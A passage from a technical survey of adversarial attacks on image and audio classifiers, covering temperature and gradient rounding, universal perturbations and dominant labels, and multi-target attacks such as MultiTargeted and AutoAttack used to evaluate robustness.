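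Temperature has a second role, in the attack itself. Dividing the logits by a positive number changes no labels, so temperature scaling can't remove an adversarial example. But an attack that computes the cross-entropy at temperature $T$ splits the weight among the wrong classes in proportion to $e^{z_j/T}$:

| Temperature | Confidence in the true class | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
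| 0.5 | 99.7% | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 93.4% | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 44.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |

At temperature 4, the four-step attack takes a different path. The image becomes A only at the third step instead of the second, because more of the effort goes into B and C. After the fourth step A leads B by 1.46 points instead of 3.70, and the model, used at its normal temperature of 1, classifies the image as A with 76% confidence instead of 96%. A still wins in this idealised case. In a real network, differences between the logit gradients could overturn the smaller lead more easily, so a high temperature should make the final class less predictable. (Fuzziness tuning, a method for transfer attacks, makes use of temperature in this way.)

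An attacker with white-box access can compute the loss at any temperature, regardless of the one the model uses. Evaluations that ignore this can make a model look more secure than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how a very high or very low temperature disrupts an attack's search on text classifiers without making the classifiers robust.

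### When the gradient rounds to zero

Very large logits can cause a different problem by shrinking the cross-entropy gradient until the computer rounds it to zero, as happened with Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 model.

Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, showed how much rounding can matter. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, often 100, and records the probabilities it gives the training images. A second network of the same design learns to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature 100, but runs at temperature 1 in use. Because its logits were divided by 100 during training, it learned to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

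If the logit gap between the true class and A grows from 3 to 300, A's probability falls to about $10^{-130}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient and its sign are then also zero, and the attack does not change the image.

Rounding can also distort the gradient before reducing it to zero. Once A trails by about 17 points, the computer rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1 but can still store A's tiny probability. In a typical implementation, the true-class term then becomes zero, leaving only the wrong-class terms. The result happens to match the incorrect formula in Hou and colleagues' lemma.

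Defensive distillation reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then tried attacks that use the logits instead of the probabilities, and these succeeded on every image tested. They also got an older optimisation attack to work again by dividing the logits by the distillation temperature.

Rounding does not explain everything, because FGSM still performed badly on distilled networks after the same division. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. Distillation also increased the average $\ell_2$ length of their perturbations from 0.33 to 0.60 for randomly chosen targets on CIFAR-10, which is more than their description of the defence as adding "almost no value" suggests. But they found no benefit from higher temperatures on MNIST, where the correlation between distillation temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example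 was −0.05 across temperatures from 1 to 100.

### Whether overconfidence causes the pattern

Since attacks often end in a runner-up class with high confidence, it is tempting to blame both on overconfidence. Temperature offers a way to separate them. Dividing the logits by $T$ divides the gap between the true class and class $j$ by $T$, but it also divides the pairwise gradient by $T$, so the distance to the boundary stays the same:

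$$\frac{(z_y-z_j)/T}{\|g_j\|_2/T} = \frac{z_y-z_j}{\|g_j\|_2}$$

A model can become overconfident or underconfident without any wrong class getting nearer to the input, but the change can affect how strongly the cross-entropy gradient favours the leading wrong class. Overconfidence can strengthen the tendency to land in high-probability wrong classes if it comes from large logits in general, but not if it comes only from a high true-class logit, because each wrong class's share of the total wrong-class probability doesn't depend on that logit.

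The experiments also suggest that overconfidence is not the main reason adversarial examples land in a few classes. The MNIST errors fell in a few classes despite their low confidence. Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident than normal ones, yet Gao and colleagues got 99% of the possible successes against adversarially trained networks by targeting only the three highest-ranked wrong classes. However, Gao and colleagues measured which classes an attack can reach, rather than where an untargeted attack ends.

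*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks is almost always highly confident about inputs far from anything in the training data. ReLU networks, which replace negative internal values with zero, are piecewise linear. An input that moves far enough in one direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the fastest-growing logits are tied, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing, and the probability of its class approaches 1.

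An adversarial perturbation with a budget of 8/255 stays close to a real photograph, so the theorem does not apply to it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that even the most extreme image can't go far enough for the full result, because pixel values are bounded. Something similar does happen with images that resemble nothing. In *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), gradient attacks produced unrecognisable noise that CIFAR-10 models, including two trained against PGD, classified with around 99.99% confidence. The attacker chose the class in these cases, so the results don't show which class an untargeted attack on a photograph would reach.

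Stutz and colleagues tried to remove the high confidence directly. In their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), half of each training batch consists of adversarial examples made by maximising the probability of the most probable wrong class. The network does not learn to classify these correctly. Its training target is a mixture of the true label and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes:

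$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \cdot \text{true label} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)^{10}$$

With ten classes, a perturbation that uses a tenth of the budget lowers the target for the true class to 41%. At half the budget, the target is 10.1%, almost the same as for any other class. In use, the model rejects any image it classifies with confidence below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the model keeps 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

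The table compares CCAT with standard adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. Both models use a rejection threshold, and the table shows each model's error rate on the images it did not reject. Both were trained only against max-norm attacks with a budget of 0.03.

| Dataset | Attack | Standard adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Max norm, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% |
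| SVHN | Max norm, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$ norm, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ norm, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT helps most against attacks that neither model was trained on. On CIFAR-10 it also made fewer errors than the other model on clean images before any were rejected, 10.1% compared with 16.6%. But against the attack CCAT was trained on, most of the CIFAR-10 images that passed the confidence threshold were still misclassified. Training a network to give low confidence near its training images evidently does not remove all the nearby points where it gives high confidence to a wrong class.

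These figures come from the method's designers, who tested it hard, using seven types of attack and 84 restarts in total for the max norm on SVHN. The best single attempt produced an error rate of 23.6%, far below the 39.1% from all attempts combined. For standard adversarial training, the corresponding figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Confident errors are thus harder to find in a CCAT network, and a longer search might find more. Stutz and colleagues report error rates but not which classes the attacks ended in. Comparing the clean rank of those classes in a CCAT network and a normally trained network of the same design would test more directly whether confidence affects which class an attack reaches.

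## One perturbation for all images: dominant labels

PGD and DeepFool compute a new perturbation for every image. An attacker computes a universal perturbation $v$ only once and then adds it to any image. The model then tends to misclassify images of unrelated classes into the same few classes, which its class rankings for the clean images would not predict.

### Computing a universal perturbation

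Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set two conditions. The perturbation must stay within the budget, and it must change the model's answer on at least a chosen share $r$ of images:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad P_x\big[f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big] \geq r$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the model predicts. The share of images whose predicted class changes is the fooling rate. The algorithm builds $v$ from many small DeepFool perturbations:

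1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next training image $x$, and skip it if adding $v$ already changes its label.
3. Otherwise, run DeepFool from $x+v$ to find the smallest extra perturbation that changes the label.
4. Add the extra perturbation to $v$ and project the result back into the budget.
5. After a pass through all the images, measure the fooling rate. Stop if it has reached $r$, or else make another pass.

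With 10,000 training images and a max-norm budget of 10/255, the fooling rate on ImageNet validation images ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, an older convolutional network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet, with an arrow from class $i$ to class $j$ if the perturbation sent most images of class $i$ to class $j$. The graph had separate clusters, and most of the arrows in each cluster pointed to one class, which the researchers called a dominant label. The attack did not target these classes, because DeepFool always moves an image toward the nearest boundary.

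The graph shows the pattern without measuring it. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, give figures for a newer attack, which works on the features $h(x)$ that feed the network's last layer. It adjusts $v$ to make the features of the perturbed image point in a different direction from those of the clean image, by minimising

$$\frac{h(x) \cdot h(x+v)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(x+v)\|}$$

This loss does not include any class, not even the true one. The table shows the fooling rate on ImageNet, again with a budget of 10/255, and the share of predictions that fell in the most common classes. The three DeiT models are vision transformers.

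| Model | Fooling rate | Most common class | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| ResNet152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
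| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |

On clean images, each class would get about 0.1% of the predictions. A universal perturbation can fool a network without making one class dominate the predictions. AlexNet had one of the highest fooling rates, yet nearly two fifths of its predictions on perturbed images fell outside the five most common classes.

### Why the destination is not the runner-up

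VGG16 classified 93% of the perturbed images as "brain coral". That class can't be the runner-up for most photographs of dogs, vehicles and kitchen equipment, since the leading wrong classes usually resemble the true class. Ye and colleagues don't report where "brain coral" ranked on the clean images, but it probably ranked low for most of them.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, offer a mechanism. They found fixed directions in pixel space along which a class's logit changes in almost the same way whatever the starting image. In one CIFAR-10 network, adding a faint pattern of diamond stripes turned a deer, and most other images, into a "frog". If a universal perturbation behaves like this for every class, then

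$$z_j(x+v) \approx z_j(x) + s_j$$

where the shift $s_j$ depends on the class but not on the image. In the four-class example, suppose that $v$ adds 7 to C's logit and leaves the others alone. C rises from 0 to 7 and overtakes the true class at 6, although it started last. The same happens on any image where C trails the leading class by less than 7 points, and the order of the classes in between makes no difference.

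This doesn't explain how an untargeted algorithm settles on C. A likely answer is a feedback similar to the one within a single image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compute universal perturbations by raising the average margin loss over a batch of $m$ images. Ignoring the cap they place on each image's loss, the gradient is

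$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x\big(z_{r_i} - z_{y_i}\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$ and $r_i$ is its current runner-up. At first the runner-ups are mostly different, so each gets little weight. If two of 32 images share one, that class gets twice the weight of the others. But $v$ is common to the batch, so raising the shared class's logit can raise it on all 32 images and make it the runner-up on more of them. Its weight then grows again. Zhang and colleagues deliberately let the algorithm find a dominant class in this way, though they don't report how the runner-ups change during the attack.

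### Large regions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images.

*Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) studies dominant labels in sound instead of images, using a small convolutional network that sorts one-word recordings into twelve classes. The researchers computed ten universal perturbations with a version of the original algorithm. For nine of the ten, most of the errors fell in "left", "unknown" or both. They then gave the network a million random inputs, drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible recordings. It classified every one as "silence", which was never a dominant label.

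That counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, in which what matters is how much of the whole input space a class fills. It is weaker evidence about the space near real recordings, because uniform noise sounds nothing like speech, and a class could fill a tiny part of the whole space and still surround most of the real data.

Vadillo and colleagues also barred the algorithm from moving towards "left". "Unknown" then dominated in nine of ten runs. When they barred both classes, "up" dominated in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The average fooling rate fell only from 37.9% to 33.8%, so other classes worked almost as well for the attack. If region size explains dominance, several classes must have regions large enough to make them dominant.

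*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that small universal perturbations exist when the decision boundary curves towards many images along the same directions. This explains how one vector can change the labels of many images, but it doesn't imply that the new labels fall in a few classes.

### A perturbation that outweighs the image

Zhang and colleagues propose that a universal perturbation contains the features of a class, and that the network treats the image it is added to as noise. To test this, they fed VGG19 the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two added together, and compared the three lists of 1,000 logits using Pearson correlation. A correlation near 1 between the perturbation's logits and the combined logits means the perturbation largely determines the output.

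They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the sum of the two photographs got the same label as one of them, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time.

For a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the combined logits followed the perturbation and had almost no correlation with the image. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the image, though less strongly. With PGD perturbations made for one image, the result reversed: the combined logits followed the image, even though the network misclassified it. This fits the difference in destinations. When the image still supplies most of the logits, its own ranking can influence the wrong class, whereas a perturbation that outweighs the image imposes the same class everywhere. (The main comparison uses a single photograph, so the strength of the effect may vary.)

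Ye and colleagues found the same link in a simpler way. They gave each of their nine networks the universal perturbation by itself, and all nine predicted the class that most of the perturbed images ended in.

Agreement alone doesn't show which causes which, but Vadillo and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction. They made 100 perturbations for each of the twelve classes without using any recordings, by maximising the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to that class. They then added these perturbations to real recordings. On average, 83% to 96% of the recordings that changed label moved to the chosen class. The average fooling rate was lowest for "yes", at 16.9%, and highest for "left" (32.6%), "unknown" (30.3%) and "up" (25.5%). These three classes also came to dominate in the untargeted attack, with "up" taking over after the other two were barred.

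This is the strongest evidence for the feature explanation. It suggests that a label is dominant because the network responds more readily to small amounts of that class's features, but it comes from one small audio network.

On images, the attacker can also choose the dominant label. Zhang and colleagues aimed universal perturbations at eight ImageNet classes, using photographs from another dataset, Pascal VOC, as backgrounds. On average, the perturbations moved 74.7% of ImageNet images into the chosen class on VGG16 and 46.9% on AlexNet, about as many as when the backgrounds came from ImageNet. White images and random noise worked less well as backgrounds.

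Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few neurons account for most of the activity. In the early layers, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the deepest layers, the entropy of the perturbed images was much lower and close to that of the perturbation alone. Fine-tuning seven networks to classify low-entropy examples correctly cut the average success rate of targeted universal attacks from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. This supports the idea that a few strong features dominate, but the attacker had chosen the class in advance, so the experiment doesn't show why untargeted attacks tend to produce a particular class.

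### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, for the features of all images in a class to converge until they nearly coincide at the class average. Ye and colleagues argue that this makes universal perturbations possible, because a perturbation that moves one image of a class should move the others too. They designed their attack for the layer where the collapse occurs. On six convolutional networks, it had a higher fooling rate than every earlier method they compared, by one to three percentage points.

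Computing the perturbation from one image per class instead of fifty lowered the fooling rate by less than one percentage point on every network, so one husky image evidently represents the others well. But collapse within classes explains only why huskies get the same wrong label as each other, not why huskies and teapots do.

When they used only 32 training images, plus random rotations and flips, the fooling rate was still between 87.9% and 97.2%. Those images can represent at most 32 of the 1,000 classes, so the perturbation must exploit something that different classes share.

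Ye and colleagues also report that the features became more tightly grouped after the attack, relative to the distance between groups. But they grouped the perturbed images by predicted class, and images that a network puts in the same class tend to have similar features, whatever led to the prediction.

### One filter for all images

A shared destination doesn't require a fixed perturbation. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, use a small convolutional filter, a grid of weights $k$ that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. They add the filtered image to the original:

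$$x^{adv} = x + x * k$$

The weights are the same for every image, but the perturbation $x * k$ depends on the image's own edges and textures. An untargeted attack on a set of training images determines the weights.

With a 5 by 5 filter on a ResNet-50, 39.1% of the successful attacks ended in "window screen", and the next most common class accounted for only 1.6%. The perturbation typically changed each pixel value by about 8 out of 255 (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30). At about 25 out of 255, the most common classes were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%), and none of the top five classes were the same as at the lower strength. Warnecke and Rieck optimised a separate filter for each strength, so either the filter or the strength could explain the change in classes.

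"Window screen" and "brain coral" are classes with a fine, repeated pattern, which a filter or a faint perturbation could plausibly imitate across a whole image. "Swing" and "mountain bike" fit this explanation less well. The preprint is also unfinished and has the placeholders "X" and "Y" where it should give the total number of classes reached at each strength.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

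Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images and found that most lay close to a small set of shared directions. A random combination of 100 such directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a completely random vector of the same length. Reporting the new labels would have made this a useful test of region size, but they only counted how many labels changed. If images end up in certain classes because those classes have large regions nearby, different random combinations should keep producing the same dominant labels. If the new label depends on the perturbation's own features instead, it should change with the combination and match the class that the network predicts for the combination alone.

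Vadillo and colleagues' audio experiment would also be worth repeating on ImageNet. Researchers could make a perturbation for each of the 1,000 classes without using any photographs, rank the classes by fooling rate, and check whether the highest-ranked classes are the dominant labels of a separate untargeted attack.

Ye and colleagues attacked only fully trained networks. To test whether dominant labels depend on neural collapse, one could save copies of a network throughout training and attack each copy the same way. If the attack already moves most images to one label in an early copy, whose features still vary widely within each class, then dominant labels don't depend on collapse.

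## White-box attacks that try several wrong classes

Researchers usually rate a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If an attack misses a wrong class it could have reached, the image still counts as correctly classified, and the model looks more robust than it is. This happened in the example with unequal gradient lengths, where an attack on the margin loss used up its budget moving towards A although B was within reach.

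Carlini and Wagner regarded an untargeted attack as the best of all targeted ones. For the margin loss, with $x'$ standing for any image within the budget, this can be written as

$$\max_{x'}\,\max_{t \neq y}\,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y}\,\max_{x'}\,(z_t - z_y)$$

The two sides are equal for any model, because the order of the two maxima makes no difference. The left side corresponds to a single search that targets whichever wrong class currently ranks highest, while the right side corresponds to a separate search for each wrong class, after which the attacker keeps the best result. Gradient steps don't always find the maximum, so one approach can succeed where the other fails.

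### One target per restart

Gowal and colleagues built the second kind of search into PGD and called it MultiTargeted. It replaces the margin loss with the difference between one chosen wrong logit and the true logit, $L_t = z_t - z_y$, and changes the chosen class from one restart to the next:

1. List the target classes, normally all the wrong ones.
2. Take a target $t$ from the list and a random starting point within the budget.
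3. Run PGD on $L_t$ for a fixed number of steps.
4. Keep the image if the model puts it in any wrong class, whether or not that class is $t$.
5. Repeat with new starting points, then with the next target.

Step 4 makes this an untargeted attack, even though each run has a target. The attack need not use more compute than ordinary PGD. On a ten-class dataset, an attacker with enough compute for 180 restarts can run 20 for each of the nine wrong classes.

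In Gowal and colleagues' example where the image is a single number, two ordinary restarts succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each of the two wrong classes and always succeeds, because the run aimed at the reachable class moves in the right direction from any starting point. In a harder version, the reachable class scores higher than the other wrong class in only a small part of the permitted range. Two ordinary restarts then succeed 25% of the time (about 13% for a single restart), while MultiTargeted still always succeeds.

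The example generalises to a theorem. If every logit is a linear function of the pixels within the budget, MultiTargeted finds the highest possible margin loss with one restart per wrong class. The proof is short. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is then linear too, so its gradient is the same everywhere and it has no false peaks. The permitted images form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, so nothing blocks the climb. Under the max norm, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the run aimed at $t$ reaches

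$$(z_t - z_y) + \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_1$$

where the logits and the pairwise gradient $g_t$ are those of the clean image. This is positive exactly when the distance to the boundary with class $t$ is less than $\varepsilon$. Each run therefore tests whether one boundary is within the budget, and the best of the runs is the best untargeted attack. The margin loss offers no such guarantee even on a linear model, because it can have several peaks.

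Gowal and colleagues found that ordinary PGD does worst when few wrong classes are reachable. They tested this on random linear classifiers with different numbers of classes, and they point out that having few reachable classes is characteristic of a good classifier. If real networks behave similarly, ordinary attacks will overstate robustness more for better defences.

With 999 wrong classes, even one restart per class takes a lot of computation. Gowal and colleagues therefore allow the attack to target only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits. In the four-class example, $T = 2$ gives A and B. This shortcut uses the logit ranking to predict which classes the attack can reach, so its success rate also tests that prediction.

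### Where the extra targets help

Gowal and colleagues compared the two attacks with the same number of gradient steps. They tuned ordinary PGD separately for each model but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted, which if anything favours PGD. MultiTargeted lowered accuracy from 44.51% to 44.05% on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and from 53.70% to 53.07% on a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

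The second difference amounts to 63 of the 10,000 test images. The TRADES network classifies 84.92% of clean images correctly, so MultiTargeted changed the label of about 3,185 of them. Ordinary PGD missed about 2% of those. Combining all the attacks lowered the accuracy only to 53.05%, so PGD found almost nothing that MultiTargeted had missed.

With $T = 2$ and equal computation, MultiTargeted clearly beat PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 networks, all but the one from Mądry and colleagues. It also beat PGD on all three ImageNet networks, where two classes are 0.2% of the wrong classes. One of those networks had additional layers to remove noise from its features. It appeared more robust than the same network without those layers under ordinary PGD, but about equally robust under MultiTargeted. An attack that misses reachable classes can therefore change which defence appears more robust, as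 well as how robust each one appears.

MNIST is the exception. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of Mądry and colleagues' network, which puts it outside the theorem's conditions, so a search aimed at the right class can stop at a local maximum. To check this, they trained two MNIST networks, one of similar size and one much smaller that behaved more linearly. The table shows the accuracy under attack.

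| MNIST network | PGD, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 restarts per class | MultiTargeted, 180 restarts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Similar size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

The first two attacks use equal computation, and MultiTargeted beats PGD only on the small network, as the explanation predicts. On the other two, it needs nine times as many steps to match PGD. The comparison covers only three networks, and the small one differs from the others in being much less robust as well as in linearity.

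### Nine targets in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, includes this idea in a standard test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, untargeted, with a single run.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, the search for the nearest boundary, aimed at the same number of classes.
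- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only nine wrong classes, so the ranking excludes none, but it excludes 90 on CIFAR-100 and 990 on ImageNet. The limit is also a practical necessity for FAB, because the untargeted version computes the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only one boundary per run.

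Unlike the DLR loss, the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein compared attacks using the two losses on 43 models. With the margin loss, the models still classified up to 21 percentage points more images correctly than with the DLR loss, and at most 5 points fewer.

The DLR loss needs a different denominator when it has a target. In the four-class example, the highest logit is 6 and the third-highest is B's, at 2. An attack aimed at B with the original denominator would have the loss (2 − 6)/(6 − 2) = −1. Small changes in B's logit alter the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays at −1 and its gradient is zero. Croce and Hein therefore use the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits:

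$$L_{DLR,\,t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)/2}$$

With B as the target, the loss is now −4/5. Its derivative is +0.12 with respect to B's logit, −0.04 for the true class's logit, −0.08 for C's and zero for A's. The attack can therefore raise B's logit regardless of the runner-up's.

The targeted version found more errors than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though it also had more runs per image (nine versus five). On MNIST it was better on only two of nine models, which matches Gowal and colleagues' exception. Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST.

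Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable component. The accuracy it left was always less than 12 points above that left by the best of the four attacks, while for cross-entropy the gap reached 89 points.

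AutoAttack soon became the usual first test of a new defence. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. Developers could follow AutoAttack with attacks designed for their own model's weaknesses. At least in 2022, then, the standard evaluation used the model's ranking of classes on the clean image to choose which of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes to target.

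### Starting from different outputs

Output diversification changes the starting points instead of the targets. The version in *Diversity can be Transferred* draws a random weight $w_j$ between −1 and 1 for every class and takes two steps that raise

$$\sum_j w_j\,z_j$$

before ordinary PGD takes over. A class that ranked low on the clean image can receive a large positive weight, and the true class can receive a negative one. Each restart draws new weights, so different wrong classes have a chance to be ahead when PGD begins. This resembles MultiTargeted with random mixtures of classes, except that the mixture guides only the first two steps.

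The paper also measured how much the logits vary between ordinary restarts. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the logits at ten random starting points around the same image were on average only 0.38 apart. Two steps of PGD from such points increased the distance only to 0.43, while two diversifying steps increased it to 6.41. With logits so close together, ordinary restarts will usually have the same leading wrong class after two steps, unless two classes are nearly tied. These distances are more direct evidence than success rates that random restarts tend to move toward the same wrong classes.

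With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, the diversified starts lowered accuracy as follows. All the attacks used the margin loss.

| Adversarially trained network | Random starts | Diversified starts |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The gain is again smallest on MNIST. *Diversity can be Transferred* suggests that the MNIST network contains fewer non-linear transformations, so random pixel changes already vary the outputs. But Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST networks behaved less linearly near the test images than the CIFAR-10 networks. The two claims are compatible if "non-linear" refers to the number of layers in the first and local curvature in the second. Local curvature seems to explain the attack better, because it can lead nearby starting points to different peaks.

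A tuned version of the method reached 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 network with 3,000 gradient steps per image. Gowal and colleagues' best result, from MultiTargeted with some runs on the ordinary margin loss added, was 44.03% with 200,000 steps. This difference in steps greatly overstates how inefficient targeting is, because their attack levelled off as they added steps and restarts, and far fewer steps would have given nearly the same result.

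### Splitting the loss

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, describe a failure that depends less on which wrong class the attack targets. The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the leading wrong logit and one that lowers the true logit. If the parts point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one and can fail to find an adversarial example.

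Their illustration uses a classifier with two classes and an image made of a single number, which the attack can change by up to 2 in either direction. Increasing the number quickly lowers the true logit, but it also lowers the wrong logit, which stays below the true one. Decreasing the number causes an error. The margin loss leads the attack to increase the number because the true logit initially falls faster than the wrong one. Choosing a different target couldn't help, since there is only one wrong class.

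Margin decomposition, the remedy Ma and colleagues propose, uses only one part of the margin loss for the first 20 of 100 steps, then switches to the full loss. One restart begins by raising the highest wrong logit, and the next begins by lowering the true logit. On four of the defences they examined, raising the wrong logit alone for the whole attack worked better than using the full loss. For one image, the attack could succeed even by moving in a direction that raised the true logit.

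Against 17 variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, margin decomposition lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 6.4 percentage points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks using the same number of steps. It also started with much larger steps than PGD and the diversified attack, so splitting the margin may not account for the whole gain.

The table shows the accuracy of six of the models. The last three attacks target each wrong class in turn, with 100 steps per class, so they require several times as much computation as the first three.

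| Training method | Margin loss | Diversified starts | Margin decomposition | MultiTargeted | Targeted DLR | Decomposition for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.49% | 47.23% | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.52% | 44.49% |
| TRADES | 55.07% | 54.83% | 52.74% | 52.61% | 52.53% | 52.51% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.72% |
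| Bilateral | 61.50% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 37.03% |
| Sensible | 60.68% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 35.94% | 34.87% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 37.54% |

On the first two models, all the attacks that try every class agree to within 0.2 points, and untargeted margin decomposition comes close. (PGD with cross-entropy reached 45.32% on the first model, so the margin loss was an unusually poor choice there.) The attacks agree less closely on the other four models. On the adversarial-interpolation model, MultiTargeted and targeted DLR both tried every wrong class, but MultiTargeted left two thirds of the images correctly classified and targeted DLR left 37.5%. The difference of almost 29 points must come from the loss and the way each attack chooses its steps.

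But the choice of class matters on these models too. On the same model, margin decomposition left accuracy at 45.07% without targets and 37.54% when aimed at each class. Decomposing the margin added little once the attack had targets and a suitable loss. On 13 of the 17 models, the decomposed and DLR versions of the targeted attack differed by at most 0.06 points.

Ma and colleagues think label smoothing is a common cause of the imbalance. The feature-scattering, bilateral and interpolation methods all use it. Label smoothing trains the model to give all the wrong classes similar scores, which shrinks the gradients of their logits. When Ma and colleagues added strong smoothing to a normally trained network, its accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 10.86%, but margin decomposition still fooled it on every image. Smoothing should also make the clean ranking less informative, since small differences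 then decide the order of the wrong classes, but Ma and colleagues did not measure this.

### Switching losses during the attack

Antoniou and colleagues switch between whole loss functions during a run. Their main attack uses cross-entropy for a third of its steps, the margin loss for a third and DLR for a third, and each stage starts from the image the previous stage produced. They compared it with single-loss attacks on 25 adversarially trained models, using 100 steps and no restarts.

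Each combination that included cross-entropy beat its component losses on all 25 models. Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss reduced accuracy further than the better of the two losses alone, by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Combining the margin loss with DLR gained almost nothing because both concentrate on the leading wrong class.

Starting with cross-entropy also worked better than ending with it. This is probably because cross-entropy spreads its weight over several wrong classes, so a class with a large gradient can overtake the wrong class that was most probable at first. The margin loss then targets whichever wrong class is most probable. Antoniou and colleagues observed a jump in the distance between successive images when the loss changed, which they interpret as a wider search, but they did not record which classes were leading.

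In another test, they ran the two losses separately on CIFAR-10, for 50 steps each from the clean image, and counted an attack as successful if either run succeeded. On average, this produced 0.77 points of the 1.05-point gain. Most of the gain therefore comes from the two losses succeeding on different images, and about a quarter comes from continuing where the first loss stopped.

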